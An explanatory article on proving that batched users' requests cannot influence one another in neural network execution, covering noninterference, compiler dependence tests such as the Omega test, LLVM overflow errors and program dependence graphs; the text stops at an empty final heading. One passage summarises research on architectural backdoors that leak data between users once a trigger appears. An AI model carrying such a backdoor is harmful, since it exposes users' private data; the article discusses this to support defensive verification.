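# Proving that parts of a neural network's execution cannot interact

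## What does it mean that two parts of a computation cannot interact?

A neural network is a program that computes numbers from numbers. When someone types a question, software converts the text into numbers for the network, then converts the network's output back into text. Companies that run large networks usually process several people's requests together. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes how a server collects requests from several users into a batch, sends the batch through the network in a single pass, and splits the output so that each user receives their own part. Batching lets the same hardware serve more requests. The users don't know about one another, and each assumes that nobody else's request can change their answer or end up in it.

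Static analysis, the study of a program's behaviour without running it, can sometimes prove that assumption. In the 1960s, computer scientists began to study when two parts of a program can run at the same time without corrupting each other's results. Compiler writers, whose programs translate other programs into machine instructions, used the answers to decide which loops could run in parallel. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, working on computer security, defined what it means for one user of a shared machine to have no effect on what another user sees. A proof about a batch uses both ideas, which are not equivalent.

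### One pass, two requests

A batch might contain two requests, each a short row of numbers: x₁ from Ann and x₂ from Ben. Each row is a batch entry, and together they form a table, which is a simple kind of tensor, or array of numbers with one or more dimensions. The network processes the table in steps called operators, which take in tensors and produce new ones. For instance, one operator multiplies a table by a matrix, and another replaces every negative number with zero. Some operators use the network's weights as constants. Training set these numbers, and they are the same for every request.

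A model graph describes a whole neural network as operators joined by the tensors that pass between them. Küchler and colleagues use the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) format, an open standard for these graphs. The graph has no memory between passes, so any notes a chatbot keeps about a conversation from one pass to the next must leave the graph as outputs and come back as inputs.

The graph specifies what the network computes but not how. A compiler translates the graph into kernels, the programs that carry out one or more operators on a graphics processor (GPU), and the hardware then executes the kernels' instructions. Isolation can fail at any of these levels. For example, a graph may keep the two rows apart while a faulty kernel reads one element past the end of Ann's row and into Ben's. Küchler and colleagues therefore state that their proofs about graphs assume that the server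 batches and routes requests correctly, that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, and that a user's position in the batch is either random or independent of anybody's data. They also exclude side channels, which carry information through timing or resource use rather than through computed values. If Ben's long request delays Ann's answer, for instance, Ann may learn something about Ben even though the numbers in her answer are unchanged.

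### When one step depends on another

The older strand starts from memory. For a piece of program P, let R(P) be the set of memory locations that P reads and W(P) the set that it writes. Temple University's *Interleaving, Determinate Computations, Bernstein Conditions, Precedence Graphs*, a set of course notes, gives the example `x = u + v; y = x * w`. Here R(P) = {u, v, x, w} and W(P) = {x, y}, with x in both sets. In 1966 Arthur Bernstein gave three conditions under which two pieces P and Q can safely run at the same time:

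- W(P) ∩ R(Q) = ∅: Q reads nothing that P writes.
- R(P) ∩ W(Q) = ∅: P reads nothing that Q writes.
- W(P) ∩ W(Q) = ∅: they write nothing in common.

The sets R(P) and R(Q) may overlap, because reading a location leaves it unchanged (University of Utah, *Notes on Data Dependences and Reordering Transformations*, 2011). This matters for a network because the computations for Ann and for Ben read the same weights.

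If any of the conditions fails, there is a dependence between the two pieces. Compiler writers sort dependences by the order in which the steps touch the shared location, and they add one kind that concerns branching:

- Flow dependence, `x = a + 1; y = x * 2`: the second step reads what the first wrote.
- Anti-dependence, `y = x * 2; x = a + 1`: the second step overwrites what the first has read.
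- Output dependence, `x = a + 1; x = b * 2`: both steps write to the same place.
- Control dependence, `if (a > 0) x = 5`: the test on `a` decides whether the assignment runs at all.

Flow and control dependences can carry information from one value to another. In the first line of code, changing `a` changes `y`, and in the last, changing `a` can change the final value of `x`. Anti- and output dependences arise only because two steps use the same storage location. Giving the second step a new variable removes them without changing any computed value.

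Running two activities at once despite a dependence between them can make the result unpredictable. In an example from Temple University, P sets x to 2 and then y to x − 1, while Q sets x to 3 and then y to x + 1. Depending on how the four assignments interleave, the program ends with (x, y) equal to (3, 4), (2, 1), (2, 3) or (3, 2). Bernstein's conditions are sufficient for a predictable result but not necessary. If P and Q both only write 1 to x, they violate the third condition, but x still ends up as 1.

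A compiler often cannot determine whether `a[i]` and `a[j+1]` are the same element, so the University of Utah's definition counts two accesses as dependent if they *may* refer to the same location and one of them is a write. Compilers use dependence tests to try to prove that two accesses never refer to the same location.

### When one input has no influence on another's output

Goguen and Meseguer's strand looks at values and ignores storage. Write f₁(x₁, x₂) for the output that Ann receives and f₂(x₂, x₁) for Ben's. In general, output i is independent of input j if

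fᵢ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = fᵢ(xᵢ, xⱼ′) for all xᵢ, xⱼ and xⱼ′.

Noninterference means that if Ann's request stays the same, replacing Ben's with any other request leaves her output exactly the same. In a larger batch, the other entries also stay fixed during the comparison. Ben's input influences Ann's output if, for some request of Ann's, two different requests from Ben give her different outputs. A single such case breaks noninterference, however rare it is in practice.

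Two small layers show the difference. One multiplies each row by a fixed weight matrix W that turns (a, b) into (2a + b, b). The other subtracts from each row the mean of all rows in the batch. Each layer runs on two batches. Ann's row is (1, 2) in both batches, while Ben's is (3, 4) in the first and (5, 10) in the second.

| Ben's row | Fixed weights: Ann's output | Fixed weights: Ben's output | Mean subtracted: Ann's output | Mean subtracted: Ben's output |
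|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (4, 2) | (10, 4) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (5, 10) | (4, 2) | (20, 10) | (−2, −4) | (2, 4) |

The figures for the mean-subtracting layer prove that Ben's row influences Ann's output. The figures for the fixed weights cover only two of Ben's possible rows, so they don't prove independence. The formula does, because Ann's output is x₁W, which doesn't contain x₂. With mean subtraction, Ann's output is x₁ − (x₁ + x₂)/2, or (x₁ − x₂)/2. Since Ann knows her own row, she could even recover Ben's row, (3, 4), by doubling her output and subtracting the result from x₁.

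The original definition concerned sequences of commands on a shared computer, and military systems were an early use. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) defines a domain u (a class of users, say) as noninterfering with a domain v if no action by u can influence what v later sees. The formal test deletes every action of the domains that must not affect v and requires v's outputs to stay the same. For a batch, deletion is a stricter test than replacement, because removing Ben's row changes the batch's size as well as its content. The formula above compares batches of equal shape, which fits the assumption of Küchler and colleagues that the shapes of input and output tensors are public and encode no secrets.

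The formula also treats the network as deterministic, but chatbots commonly choose their words with some randomness. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) uses a probabilistic version for such systems, in which changing the other user's input must leave the distribution of outputs unchanged.

Noninterference can hold in one direction and not the other. If Ann's output is x₁ and Ben's is x₁ + x₂, then Ben's output depends on Ann's input, but Ann's output doesn't depend on Ben's. Security policies use this asymmetry. In one of Rushby's examples, information may flow freely from unclassified users up to secret ones, but down again only through a trusted intermediary. Strangers in a batch need protection in both directions, so there are two claims to prove for a batch of two and 992 for a batch of 32.

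Statistical independence has no direction. McLean notes in *Security Models and Information Flow* that P(L | H) = P(L) exactly when P(H | L) = P(H). Correlation can also arise without any influence. McLean imagines a system that must write a value into a confidential audit file before it may write the same value into an ordinary file. The ordinary file's contents can then be predicted perfectly from the audit file, but the audit file doesn't affect them, since both files record what a user entered. Ann and Ben may similarly get similar answers because both asked about the same earthquake.

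One user's inputs can also affect another's outputs without being correlated with them. Suppose Ann's and Ben's requests are each a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and Ann's output is 1 if the two flips differ and 0 if they agree. Whatever Ben's flip is, Ann's output is 1 half the time, so his inputs and her outputs are uncorrelated. Yet if Ann's flip is held fixed, changing Ben's always changes her output. Noninterference is therefore a claim about causes. Tschantz and colleagues prove that a system has interference exactly when one user's inputs can have a causal effect on another's outputs while the other inputs stay fixed.

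Two steps can be safe to run in parallel even if one person's data affects another's result. In the layer that subtracts the mean, suppose the mean m is already in memory and the remaining steps are `y1 = x1 - m` and `y2 = x2 - m`. Both steps read m but write to different places, so Bernstein's conditions hold and the steps can run in parallel. Ben's data still affects Ann's result through m. The sum used to compute m can also run in parallel, even though every row contributes to it. The University of Utah notes classify it as a reduction, a computation that a compiler may split up and reorder if the operation is associative.

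Now take `t = 2*x1; y1 = t; t = 2*x2; y2 = t`. Ann's and Ben's steps depend on each other because they share the scratch variable `t`, and running them at the same time could give Ann Ben's result. When they run in the order written, `y1` is always twice `x1`, so Ben has no influence on it. Determining whether one user influences another therefore requires an argument about every path through the graph from Ben's input to Ann's output, not just a check for dependence between one pair of steps.

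### Why tests are not proofs

Noninterference must hold for all inputs, so testing can prove it only by trying every one. Dijkstra (1970) estimated in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing all 2⁵⁴ input pairs for a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers would take more than 10,000 years, at some tens of microseconds per pair. If Ann's and Ben's requests were each one 27-bit number, an exhaustive check of Ann's output would cover the same number of pairs. Faster machines help with that toy case, but real requests are far longer.

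Testers can only try a sample of inputs, and an adversary can hide an interaction in the inputs they miss. Küchler and colleagues study attackers who alter a network's structure so that it behaves normally until a request contains a particular trigger, and only then lets one user's data reach another user. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it.

A test can still prove that influence exists. If a tester runs the network twice from the same starting state, with Ann's request fixed and Ben's changed, any difference in Ann's output proves that Ben's request affected it. Equal outputs show only that the change had no effect in those two runs. Tschantz and colleagues prove a stronger limit for systems that an observer sees only from outside and cannot reset, such as an online advertising service. If there are at least two inputs to vary and two possible outputs, any method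 that ever declares noninterference will be wrong about some system that would have given the same responses so far but reacts to an untried input. Even a difference between runs does not prove influence in that setting, because the system may have produced it whatever the inputs were.

Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration requires looking at the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. For example, reading the formula x₁W once covered every request that Ben could send. Static analysis automates this kind of reading. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) explains that, with the right kind of approximation, static analysis can check all possible executions of a program and guarantee properties of them.

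Any method of detecting influence in all programs must approximate. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts, and Henry Rice extended the result to all non-trivial properties of what programs do, including influence. In `run(p); y1 = x2`, Ben's input reaches Ann's output only if the program p halts, so a program that could always detect influence correctly would also solve the halting problem.

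Küchler and colleagues argue that the constrained control flow of model graphs makes formal proof possible, whereas analysts of ordinary compiled programs mostly have to settle for detecting potential leaks. A graph with fixed tensor shapes and no open-ended loops has only finitely many possible inputs, so an exhaustive search could in principle determine whether two parts can interact. But such a search can take far too long, as Dijkstra's 10,000-year example shows, so approximation is still needed to get an answer in reasonable time.

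An approximate analysis of independence returns either "independent" or "maybe". It must be sound, meaning that it never returns "independent" where an influence exists. It returns "maybe" both when there is a real influence and when it is too coarse to rule one out. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returns "maybe" is sound. It is harder to certify many of the pairs that really are independent, and to do so quickly.

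A reported influence that cannot occur is a false alarm. Suppose Ann's output is (x₁ + x₂) − x₂, where x₂ is Ben's number and both are whole numbers that the machine stores exactly. Ben's number cancels, but an analysis that records only which inputs enter each sum will still return "maybe". This false alarm may waste an engineer's time or lead to the rejection of a safe network, whereas a wrong "independent" would expose users to one another. However, it is not always safe to dismiss such an alarm. In the 32-bit floating-point arithmetic common on GPUs, if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 100,000,000, the machine rounds the sum to 100,000,000, and Ann receives 0 where a smaller number from Ben would have given her 1.

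## How does a compiler prove that two array accesses never touch the same element?

Compilers look for parallel work mainly in loops, which repeat a few statements many times over different parts of an array. Running single statements side by side saves less time, as Biswas (2026), in *Dependence Testing*, a set of course slides from the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, points out. Take this loop:

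```
for i = 0 to 49:
    A[2*i] = A[2*i + 1] + 1
```

Each repetition is an iteration, `i` is the loop counter, and the expression in square brackets is a subscript, which selects one element of `A`. By Bernstein's conditions, the fifty iterations can run in parallel if none reads or writes an element that another writes. The compiler turns this question into an equation instead of listing every element, because some loops run for billions of iterations and the compiler often doesn't know a loop's length before the program runs.

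Suppose one access has the subscript f(i) and the other g(j). The counters have different letters because the accesses may happen in different iterations. They touch the same element exactly when f(i) = g(j). If at least one access is a write, a dependence requires integers i and j within the loop's bounds that solve this equation. A proof that no such integers exist holds whatever numbers the array contains, because those numbers don't appear in the equation.

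The difficulty depends on f and g. Indiana University's lecture notes *Dependence Testing* explain that the halting problem rules out a perfect test for arbitrary subscripts, and that even polynomial subscripts are too hard in general. However, practical programs mostly use linear subscripts such as 3i + 2j + 1, which multiply each counter by a fixed integer and add the results. The standard tests are for linear subscripts.

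### Two quick tests

In the loop above, the write in iteration i and the read in iteration j touch the same element if 2i = 2j + 1, which means 2i − 2j = 1. The left side is always even, so it can't equal 1. The compiler must also check whether two iterations write to the same element, but 2i = 2j only when i = j, so the iterations are independent.

The greatest common divisor (GCD) test generalises the argument about even numbers. An equation a₁i₁ + a₂i₂ + … + aₙiₙ = c has an integer solution exactly when the greatest common divisor of the coefficients divides c. In that example the divisor is 2, which does not divide 1. The test is fast, but it ignores the loop's bounds. It also cannot rule out a solution when the divisor is 1, as it often is, because 1 divides every integer.

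If two counters i and j both run from 0 to 49, `A[i]` and `A[j+100]` touch the same element only when i − j = 100. The GCD test returns "maybe" for this equation. The Banerjee test uses the bounds to compute the smallest and largest values of i − j, which are 0 − 49 = −49 and 49 − 0 = 49. Since 100 lies outside this range, the accesses never touch the same element. If the second subscript were `j+40`, the Banerjee test would correctly return "maybe", because i = 40 and j = 0 select the same element.

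Both tests are sound because each drops one condition that a collision must meet. The GCD test checks for integer solutions but ignores the loop bounds, and the Banerjee test checks within the bounds but allows fractions. Every actual collision is a solution to both relaxed problems, so if either has no solution, there is no collision.

The relaxations can also produce false alarms. For example, if `i` and `j` can each be only 0 or 1, `A[3*i]` touches elements 0 and 3 and `A[5*j+1]` touches elements 1 and 6, so the accesses never collide. A collision would require 3i − 5j = 1. The GCD test returns "maybe" because the greatest common divisor of 3 and 5 is 1. The Banerjee test also returns "maybe" because the left side ranges from −5 to 3, which includes 1. The equation has an integer solution outside the bounds (i = 2, j = 1) and a non-integer solution within them (i = 1/3, j = 0). Ruling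 out a collision requires using the bounds and the integer requirement together.

### Exact reasoning with integers

The Omega test decides whether a given set of linear equations and inequalities has an integer solution by removing variables one at a time until the answer is obvious (Pugh, 1992, *The Omega Test*).

The test begins with the equations. If some variable has the coefficient 1 or −1, the test solves for that variable and substitutes the result everywhere else. Neither variable in 3i − 5j − 1 = 0 has such a coefficient, so the test introduces a new variable that makes the coefficients smaller:

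1. The smallest coefficient is 3. The test adds one to get 4, and replaces 3, −5 and −1 by their remainders on division by 4, choosing the remainder nearest zero. All three become −1.
2. The original left side is zero, which is a multiple of 4, so −i − j − 1 must also be a multiple of 4. Call it 4s. Then i = −4s − j − 1.
3. Substituting this into the original equation and dividing by −4 gives 3s + 2j + 1 = 0.
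4. The smallest coefficient is now 2, so the test repeats the step with 3. This gives −j + 1 = 3t, or j = 1 − 3t, and then s = 2t − 1.
5. Substituting back gives i = 2 − 5t and j = 1 − 3t.

As t runs through the integers, these two formulas produce exactly the integer solutions. The bounds on i require 0 ≤ 2 − 5t ≤ 1, which means 1 ≤ 5t ≤ 2. No multiple of 5 lies between 1 and 2, so the accesses never touch the same element.

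Nested loops usually leave inequalities in several variables. To remove a variable z, the Omega test uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which combines each lower bound on z with each upper bound. If β ≤ bz and az ≤ α, where a and b are positive integers, then aβ ≤ abz ≤ bα. Dropping the middle term leaves aβ ≤ bα, which doesn't contain z. Pugh compares the result to the shadow that a solid object casts on the floor. If the shadow contains no integer point, neither does the solid. The converse can fail, because a thin solid may lie above an integer point in the shadow without containing an integer point itself.

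One of Pugh's examples, with the letters changed, is 5z ≤ x ≤ 6z. For which integers x is there an integer z? Fourier–Motzkin elimination gives 5x ≤ 6x, or x ≥ 0. Yet x = 7 would need a z between 7/6 and 7/5, where there is no integer. The Omega test therefore also computes a smaller "dark shadow", the region where the solid is thick enough to guarantee an integer point. Its formula is

bα − aβ ≥ (a − 1)(b − 1),

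which here becomes x ≥ 20. A suitable z always exists from 20 upwards and never exists below 0. In between, the test searches close to the lower bound on z, by setting 6z equal to x, x + 1, x + 2 and x + 3 in turn. It finds that the numbers 0, 5, 6, 10, 11, 12 and 15 to 18 also work.

The same numbers appear in the Frobenius coin problem, the problem of finding the largest amount of money that coins of given values cannot make exactly. With z coins worth 5 or 6 each, you can make any whole amount from 5z to 6z. The largest amount you cannot make with any number of these coins is 19. *Analysis and Application of Fourier-Motzkin Variable Elimination to Program Optimization* (Niedzielski, 2019) shows the link between this problem and the Omega test's treatment of integers.

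If a or b is 1, then (a − 1)(b − 1) = 0, so the two shadows coincide and no search is necessary. Bounds such as 0 ≤ i ≤ 49 have coefficients of 1, and none of Pugh's test cases required the search.

The compiler can also treat an unknown size as one more variable. Suppose a loop runs from 1 to n and performs `a[i+n] = a[i]`. A collision would require i + n = i′, with both i and i′ between 1 and n. Since i + n is at least n + 1 and i′ is at most n, the two accesses never collide, whatever the value of n. The compiler can also handle division of e by a fixed number m by making the quotient a variable q and adding the inequalities 0 ≤ e − mq ≤ m − 1. This helps with programs that compute a row number by dividing a position in memory by the row's length.

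### Which loop carries the dependence?

A compiler needs more than a yes or no, because a dependence may restrict one loop and leave another free. Suppose that Ann's data fill row 0 of a table, Ben's fill row 1, and a program computes:

```
for r = 0 to 1:
    for c = 1 to 3:
        A[r][c] = A[r][c-1] * x
```

Each element depends on its left neighbour in the same row. The distance vector lists how far each counter moves between the two accesses, outer loop first. Here it is (0, 1), because `r` stays the same and `c` advances by one. The direction vector keeps only the sign of each distance, here (=, <). An asterisk marks a sign the compiler can't determine.

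A loop carries a dependence if the two accesses fall in different iterations of that loop but in the same iteration of every loop around it. The leftmost entry other than "=" in the direction vector identifies this loop. The loop over columns carries the dependence above, so each row must run from left to right. The loop over rows carries none, so the two rows can run in parallel. Even when a loop carries no dependence, its iterations may still share an influence, such as a mean that an earlier step computed from both rows.

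The distance between dependent iterations also matters. In `A[i+1] = A[i] + B[i]`, each iteration needs the result of the one before. In `A[i+4] = A[i] + B[i]`, the distance is 4, so four consecutive iterations can run at the same time before the next four begin.

Directions also make it possible to prove that two rows are separate when a kernel sees them only as one long array. If each row has four elements, row r and column c occupy position 4r + c. Two accesses collide if

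4r + c = 4r′ + c′.

This equation always has solutions, because every access collides with itself. The compiler therefore adds the condition r < r′ to compare only different rows, and rewrites the equation as 4(r′ − r) = c − c′. The left side is at least 4, and the right side is at most 3 if both column counters run from 0 to 3, so the rows never overlap.

If a faulty kernel instead lets c run to 4, one element past the end of the row, the right side can reach 4 and the equation has the solution r = 0, c = 4, r′ = 1, c′ = 0. This is the earlier overrun from Ann's row into Ben's, and the test no longer proves that the rows are separate. The argument works only if the row length is a known number, because with an unknown length w the position is w·r + c, which multiplies two unknowns and is no longer linear.

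Each loop in a nest can have the direction <, = or >, so L nested loops have 3ᴸ combinations, or 81 for four loops. Testing them one at a time would be slow. The Omega test instead represents the distances as variables and eliminates all other variables, which leaves inequalities that describe all possible distances at once.

### What does exactness cost?

Integer programming, the general problem of finding integer solutions to linear inequalities, is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and the Omega test can take exponential time. Compiler writers long assumed that exact tests were too slow, so they developed fast tests for the most common subscripts.

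Biswas's slides set out the approach of Goff, Kennedy and Tseng (1991), in *Practical Dependence Testing*, which sorts pairs of subscripts by how many loop counters they contain:

- With no counter, as in `A[4]` and `A[5]`, the compiler compares two constants.
- With one counter and equal coefficients, as in `A[4*i+1]` and `A[4*i+5]`, it divides the difference of the constants by the coefficient. Here the distance is 4/4 = 1. If the result is not an integer, or is larger than the loop's range, there is no dependence.
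- With one counter and unequal coefficients, other short formulas apply. For example, `A[i]` and `A[N-i+1]` run towards each other and cross in the middle of the array, so the compiler can split the loop there and run each half in parallel.
- With several counters, the compiler turns to more general methods such as the GCD and Banerjee tests.

Two accesses to a multidimensional array are independent if their subscripts can never match in one of the dimensions. They are also independent if each dimension could match on its own but all of them can't match at once. Suppose a loop writes `A[i+1][i+2]` and reads `A[i][i]`. The first dimension matches only if the read comes one iteration after the write, and the second only if it comes two iterations after. The Delta test, which Goff and colleagues developed for such cases, finds this contradiction by applying the distance found in one dimension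 to the others.

Pugh reports the figures from two 1991 studies that measured how many cases such methods handle in real programs. Goff and colleagues found that 97% of cases in several benchmark collections, including SPEC and LINPACK, required no test for subscripts with several counters. *Efficient and Exact Data Dependence Analysis* (Maydan, Hennessy and Lam, 1991) found that comparing constants and applying a generalised GCD test settled 91% of cases in the Perfect Club benchmarks. For the remaining 9%, three more special-purpose tests applied to 86% of the distinct cases. One of these tests handles inequalities that each contain a single variable.

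These percentages count comparisons between accesses, not loops. A loop may contain many pairs, and a single unresolved pair can prevent the compiler from parallelizing the loop. The percentages also include cases where the tests confirmed a dependence, so they don't show how often two accesses were independent.

Pugh's timings challenged the belief that exact tests are too slow. On a workstation that executed 12 million instructions per second, the Omega test averaged between 129 and 504 microseconds per pair of accesses in five NASA benchmark programs. Reading the subscripts and loop bounds often took nearly as long, so a faster test would have saved little time. According to a University of Maryland page on the project, the test typically took 1–5% of compilation time.

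Pugh also built a deliberately difficult case:

27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45 and −10 ≤ 7x − 9y ≤ 4.

These inequalities have fractional solutions but no integer ones, and the test has to try sixteen extra equations near the boundary to prove it. That took 4.5 milliseconds. Even with two variables and three inequalities, the time can grow in proportion to the size of the coefficients, though Pugh did not expect such cases to be common in real loops.

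### Which write produced the value?

Even an exact test for shared memory can overstate how much two computations interact. In the earlier example, Ann's and Ben's steps share the scratch variable `t`, so an exact test correctly reports a dependence, even though each person's steps overwrite `t` before reading it.

*An Exact Method for Analysis of Value-based Array Data Dependences* (Pugh and Wonnacott, 1993) distinguishes memory-based from value-based dependence. If one statement writes `a[5]` and a later one reads `a[5]`, the read has a memory-based dependence on the write, even if a third statement overwrites the element in between. The read has a value-based dependence on the write only if no other write intervenes, so that it receives the value the first statement wrote.

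In 1991, Paul Feautrier published a method for finding the source of each value, which is the write that produced it. His analysis is polyhedral, meaning that it treats each iteration of a loop nest as a point with integer coordinates, and the loop bounds as the faces of a polyhedron that contains these points. For a given read, the analysis finds the last write to the same element that comes before the read in the program's order. The result is a formula for the source, often with several cases.

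Suppose a program puts Ben's number x₂ in a buffer, fills the buffer with Ann's number x₁, and then reads the first element:

```
buf[0] = x2
for i = 0 to n-1:
    buf[i] = x1
y1 = buf[0]
```

A test for shared memory finds a dependence between Ben's write and the final read. Dataflow analysis finds which write supplied the value read. If n ≥ 1, the value comes from iteration 0 of the loop, so it is Ann's. If n = 0, the loop never runs and the value is Ben's. If n is known to be at least 1, the compiler can therefore rule out the path from Ben's number to `y1` through the buffer.

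Scientific programs often reuse whole arrays in this way. *Array data flow benchmarks*, a 1993 post proposing test problems for dataflow analysis, includes code that interleaves two columns of a table in an array, `work`, and then copies `work` back. For odd k, the value in `work(k)` comes from row (k + 1)/2 of the first column, and for even k it comes from row k/2 of the second. If an outer loop repeats this for further pairs of columns, every repetition reuses the same memory, but none reads a value that an earlier one left in `work`. The compiler can therefore give each repetition its own copy of the array, which removes the dependences that `work` caused.

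A value-based test requires harder mathematics than a memory-based test because it must establish both that some pair of iterations touches the same element and that no write to that element comes between them. In *Eliminating False Data Dependence using the Omega Test* (1992), Pugh and Wonnacott explain that such questions require Presburger formulas, which go beyond integer programming. These are statements about integers that may use addition, comparison, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", but may not multiply two variables. An algorithm can decide whether any such formula is true, although the time can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. Pugh and Wonnacott extended the Omega test to handle a restricted class of these formulas.

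### Where do the equations fail?

All of these methods need a formula for each subscript, but in `A[idx[i]] = x[i]` the program reads the subscript from another array, `idx`. Iterations 0 and 2 write to the same element if `idx` contains 3, 7 and 3, but not if it contains 3, 7 and 8. A compiler that knows nothing about the contents of `idx` has to assume a dependence. If Ben's request supplies those contents, Ben chooses which elements of `A` the program writes to.

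Pugh left two of the NASA programs out of the timings because they use such index arrays extensively, and the Omega test had no special treatment for these arrays. A program can check for repeated indices when it runs, but the result holds only for the indices in that run.

A different problem, called aliasing, arises when two names refer to the same array. Suppose a function receives arrays `p` and `q` and runs `p[i+1] = q[i]` for each i from 0 to 49. If the arrays are separate, the iterations are independent. If the caller passes the same array twice, the loop becomes `p[i+1] = p[i]`, and each iteration after the first reads the element the previous one wrote. The arrays may also partly overlap, for example if `q` begins at the eleventh element of `p`.

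Before comparing subscripts, the compiler must determine whether two names can refer to the same memory. This is harder in programs that allocate memory as they run and link it with pointers (variables that hold memory addresses). In *A General Data Dependence Test for Dynamic, Pointer-Based Data Structures*, Hummel, Hendren and Nicolau found that existing methods worked well for pointers to named variables but were too conservative for memory without a name of its own.

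A third failure is more dangerous because it can make the compiler wrongly conclude that two accesses are independent. The equations use ordinary integers, but a processor stores each integer in a fixed number of bits. Eight-bit numbers, for example, run from 0 to 255 and then start again at 0. If a program computes 2i in eight bits, i = 0 and i = 128 both give 0, although in ordinary integers 2i = 2j only when i = j. The compiler's own arithmetic can also overflow.

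The dependence analysis in LLVM, a widely used open-source collection of compiler components, can wrongly report that two accesses never touch the same element. A comment in LLVM's source code describes the analysis as an incomplete implementation of the approach of Goff and colleagues. One of LLVM's test files contains a loop with 2⁶² iterations that writes to `A[2*i-2]` and to `A[2]`. The two writes touch the same element when i = 2, but the analysis reports no dependence. The developers attribute the error to an overflow when the analysis multiplies the loop's length by a coefficient. Kasuga (2025), in *Add tests where dependencies are missed due to overflow*, lists further cases and says the list is incomplete.

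A copy of LLVM's source from December 2025 includes a check for subscripts that wrap around, but the check is off by default. A later repair by Qiu, *Fix overflow of calculation in weakCrossingSIVtest*, makes one of the tests assume a dependence whenever it cannot show that its bounds are safe. The errors had limited practical effect, at least for a time, because none of the loop optimisations that used the analysis was then on by default, according to the proposal *Enabling loop-interchange*. Still, they show that a program based on a sound method can wrongly certify that two accesses are independent.

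### Different subscripts, shared storage

So far, we have assumed that different subscripts within one array refer to different places in memory. This is true of ordinary arrays but not of sparse arrays, which save space by leaving out zeros.

A common format for sparse tables stores the non-zero values column by column, along with their row numbers and the position where each column begins. Suppose column 1 contains 5 in row 1 and 7 in row 3, and column 2 contains 9 in row 2. The stored values are 5, 7, 9, and column 2 begins at position 3. If a program writes 4 to row 2 of column 1, the values become 5, 4, 7, 9, so the write to column 1 has moved column 2's data to position 4. A second processor writing to column 2 at that moment may use the old position and corrupt the table, even though the two writes have different subscripts.

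Gushin, Kim and Ahrens (2026), in *WingSpan*, present what they describe as the first dependence theory for such formats. WingSpan is a language for parallel programs on sparse arrays, which runs on ordinary multicore processors. The theory treats an array as a tree. For the table above, the top level lists the columns, the next level lists the rows within each column, and the leaves hold the values. Gushin and colleagues call each list a fiber. At any level, two parallel accesses can be related in three ways:

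- In a node dependence, they use the same entry of the same fiber.
- In a sibling dependence, they use different entries of the same fiber.
- In a cousin dependence, they use different fibers.

For example, writes to rows 2 and 3 of column 1 have a node dependence at the column level, because both pass through the entry for column 1, and a sibling dependence at the row level. Writes to row 3 of column 1 and row 2 of column 2 have a sibling dependence at the column level and a cousin dependence at the row level. An ordinary dependence test would treat both pairs as independent.

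Whether these relations cause harm depends on how the program stores each level. WingSpan gives every array a stability vector, which lists the kinds of dependence each level tolerates. An ordinary dense level tolerates all three, because it finds an entry by a fixed calculation and doesn't change when the program writes a value. The leaves tolerate siblings and cousins but not nodes, since two processors must not update the same value at once. In Finch, the compiler WingSpan builds on, every other existing level format tolerates none.

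The level dependence test reuses the classical methods. For each level, it applies a test such as Banerjee's to only the subscripts that lead to that level, then uses the direction vectors to determine which of the three relations a parallel loop could create there. The loop is safe if, at every level, all the relations found are allowed.

In a parallel loop where each iteration writes to a different column, the accesses are siblings at the column level and cousins at the row level. The sibling accesses are safe if the column level is dense. The loop passes the test if the rows are also dense, but not if they use one of Finch's existing sparse formats. WingSpan wraps the sparse level in one of several protective layers, such as one based on locks, so that parallel writes no longer corrupt the shared lists.

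## When does the absence of a dependence prove the absence of influence?

As the mean-subtracting layer showed, steps that can run in parallel may still pass on one person's data through a value that they all read. The same happens when a program divides each person's number by their sum. Here `x[0]` is Ann's number, `x[1]` is Ben's, and both are positive:

```
m = 0
for b = 0 to 1:
    m = m + x[b]
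for b = 0 to 1:
    y[b] = x[b] / m
```

The second loop carries no dependence, but Ben's number still affects Ann's result. If Ann's number is 1, her result is 0.25 when Ben's number is 3 and 0.5 when it is 1. Ben's number, `x[1]`, affects `m`, which affects Ann's result, `y[0]`.

Conversely, a reused scratch buffer creates a dependence without influence, as long as the program overwrites the whole buffer before each use. A proof about influence therefore has to follow chains of steps in which each step either produces something the next one uses or decides whether the next one runs.

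### From pairs of steps to paths

A program dependence graph records these links. It has a node for each assignment and each branch condition, and arrows of two kinds, which Mantel and Sudbrock (2013), in *Types vs. PDGs in Information Flow Analysis*, define as follows:

- Data dependence: an arrow leads from n to n′ if n assigns a variable that n′ uses, and the program has a route from n to n′ on which no other step assigns that variable.
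- Control dependence: an arrow leads from n to n′ if n is the innermost condition that decides whether n′ runs.

Reusing a scratch variable creates no arrow between its two uses, because the second assignment overwrites the first value. Two extra nodes connect the program to its users. Here, `in` assigns Ben's input and `out` uses Ann's result.

In this example, adapted from Mantel and Sudbrock, `a` is Ann's number and `b` is Ben's:

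```
1  if (b < 0)
2      while (a > 0)
3          a = a + b
4  y1 = a
```

If Ann's number is 1, she receives 0 when Ben's number is −1 and 1 when Ben's number is 1. One path in the graph is `in` → 3 → 4 → `out`, because line 3 adds Ben's number to `a` and line 4 copies `a`. Another is `in` → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → `out`, because Ben's number also determines whether the loop runs.

In their survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) distinguish explicit flows, which pass data through assignments, from implicit flows, which pass it through the program's control structure. Implicit flows are easy to miss:

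```
y1 = 0
if (x2 > 0)
    y1 = 1
```

No line copies `x2` into `y1`, but the final value of `y1` shows whether `x2` is positive. Suppose a monitor watches the program run and marks `y1` whenever an assignment to it depends on Ben's data. If `x2` is −5, the second assignment never happens, so the monitor marks nothing, but Ann still learns that Ben's number isn't positive. Finding this flow requires looking at the branch the program did not take, which a static analysis can do.

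### Why a missing path proves independence

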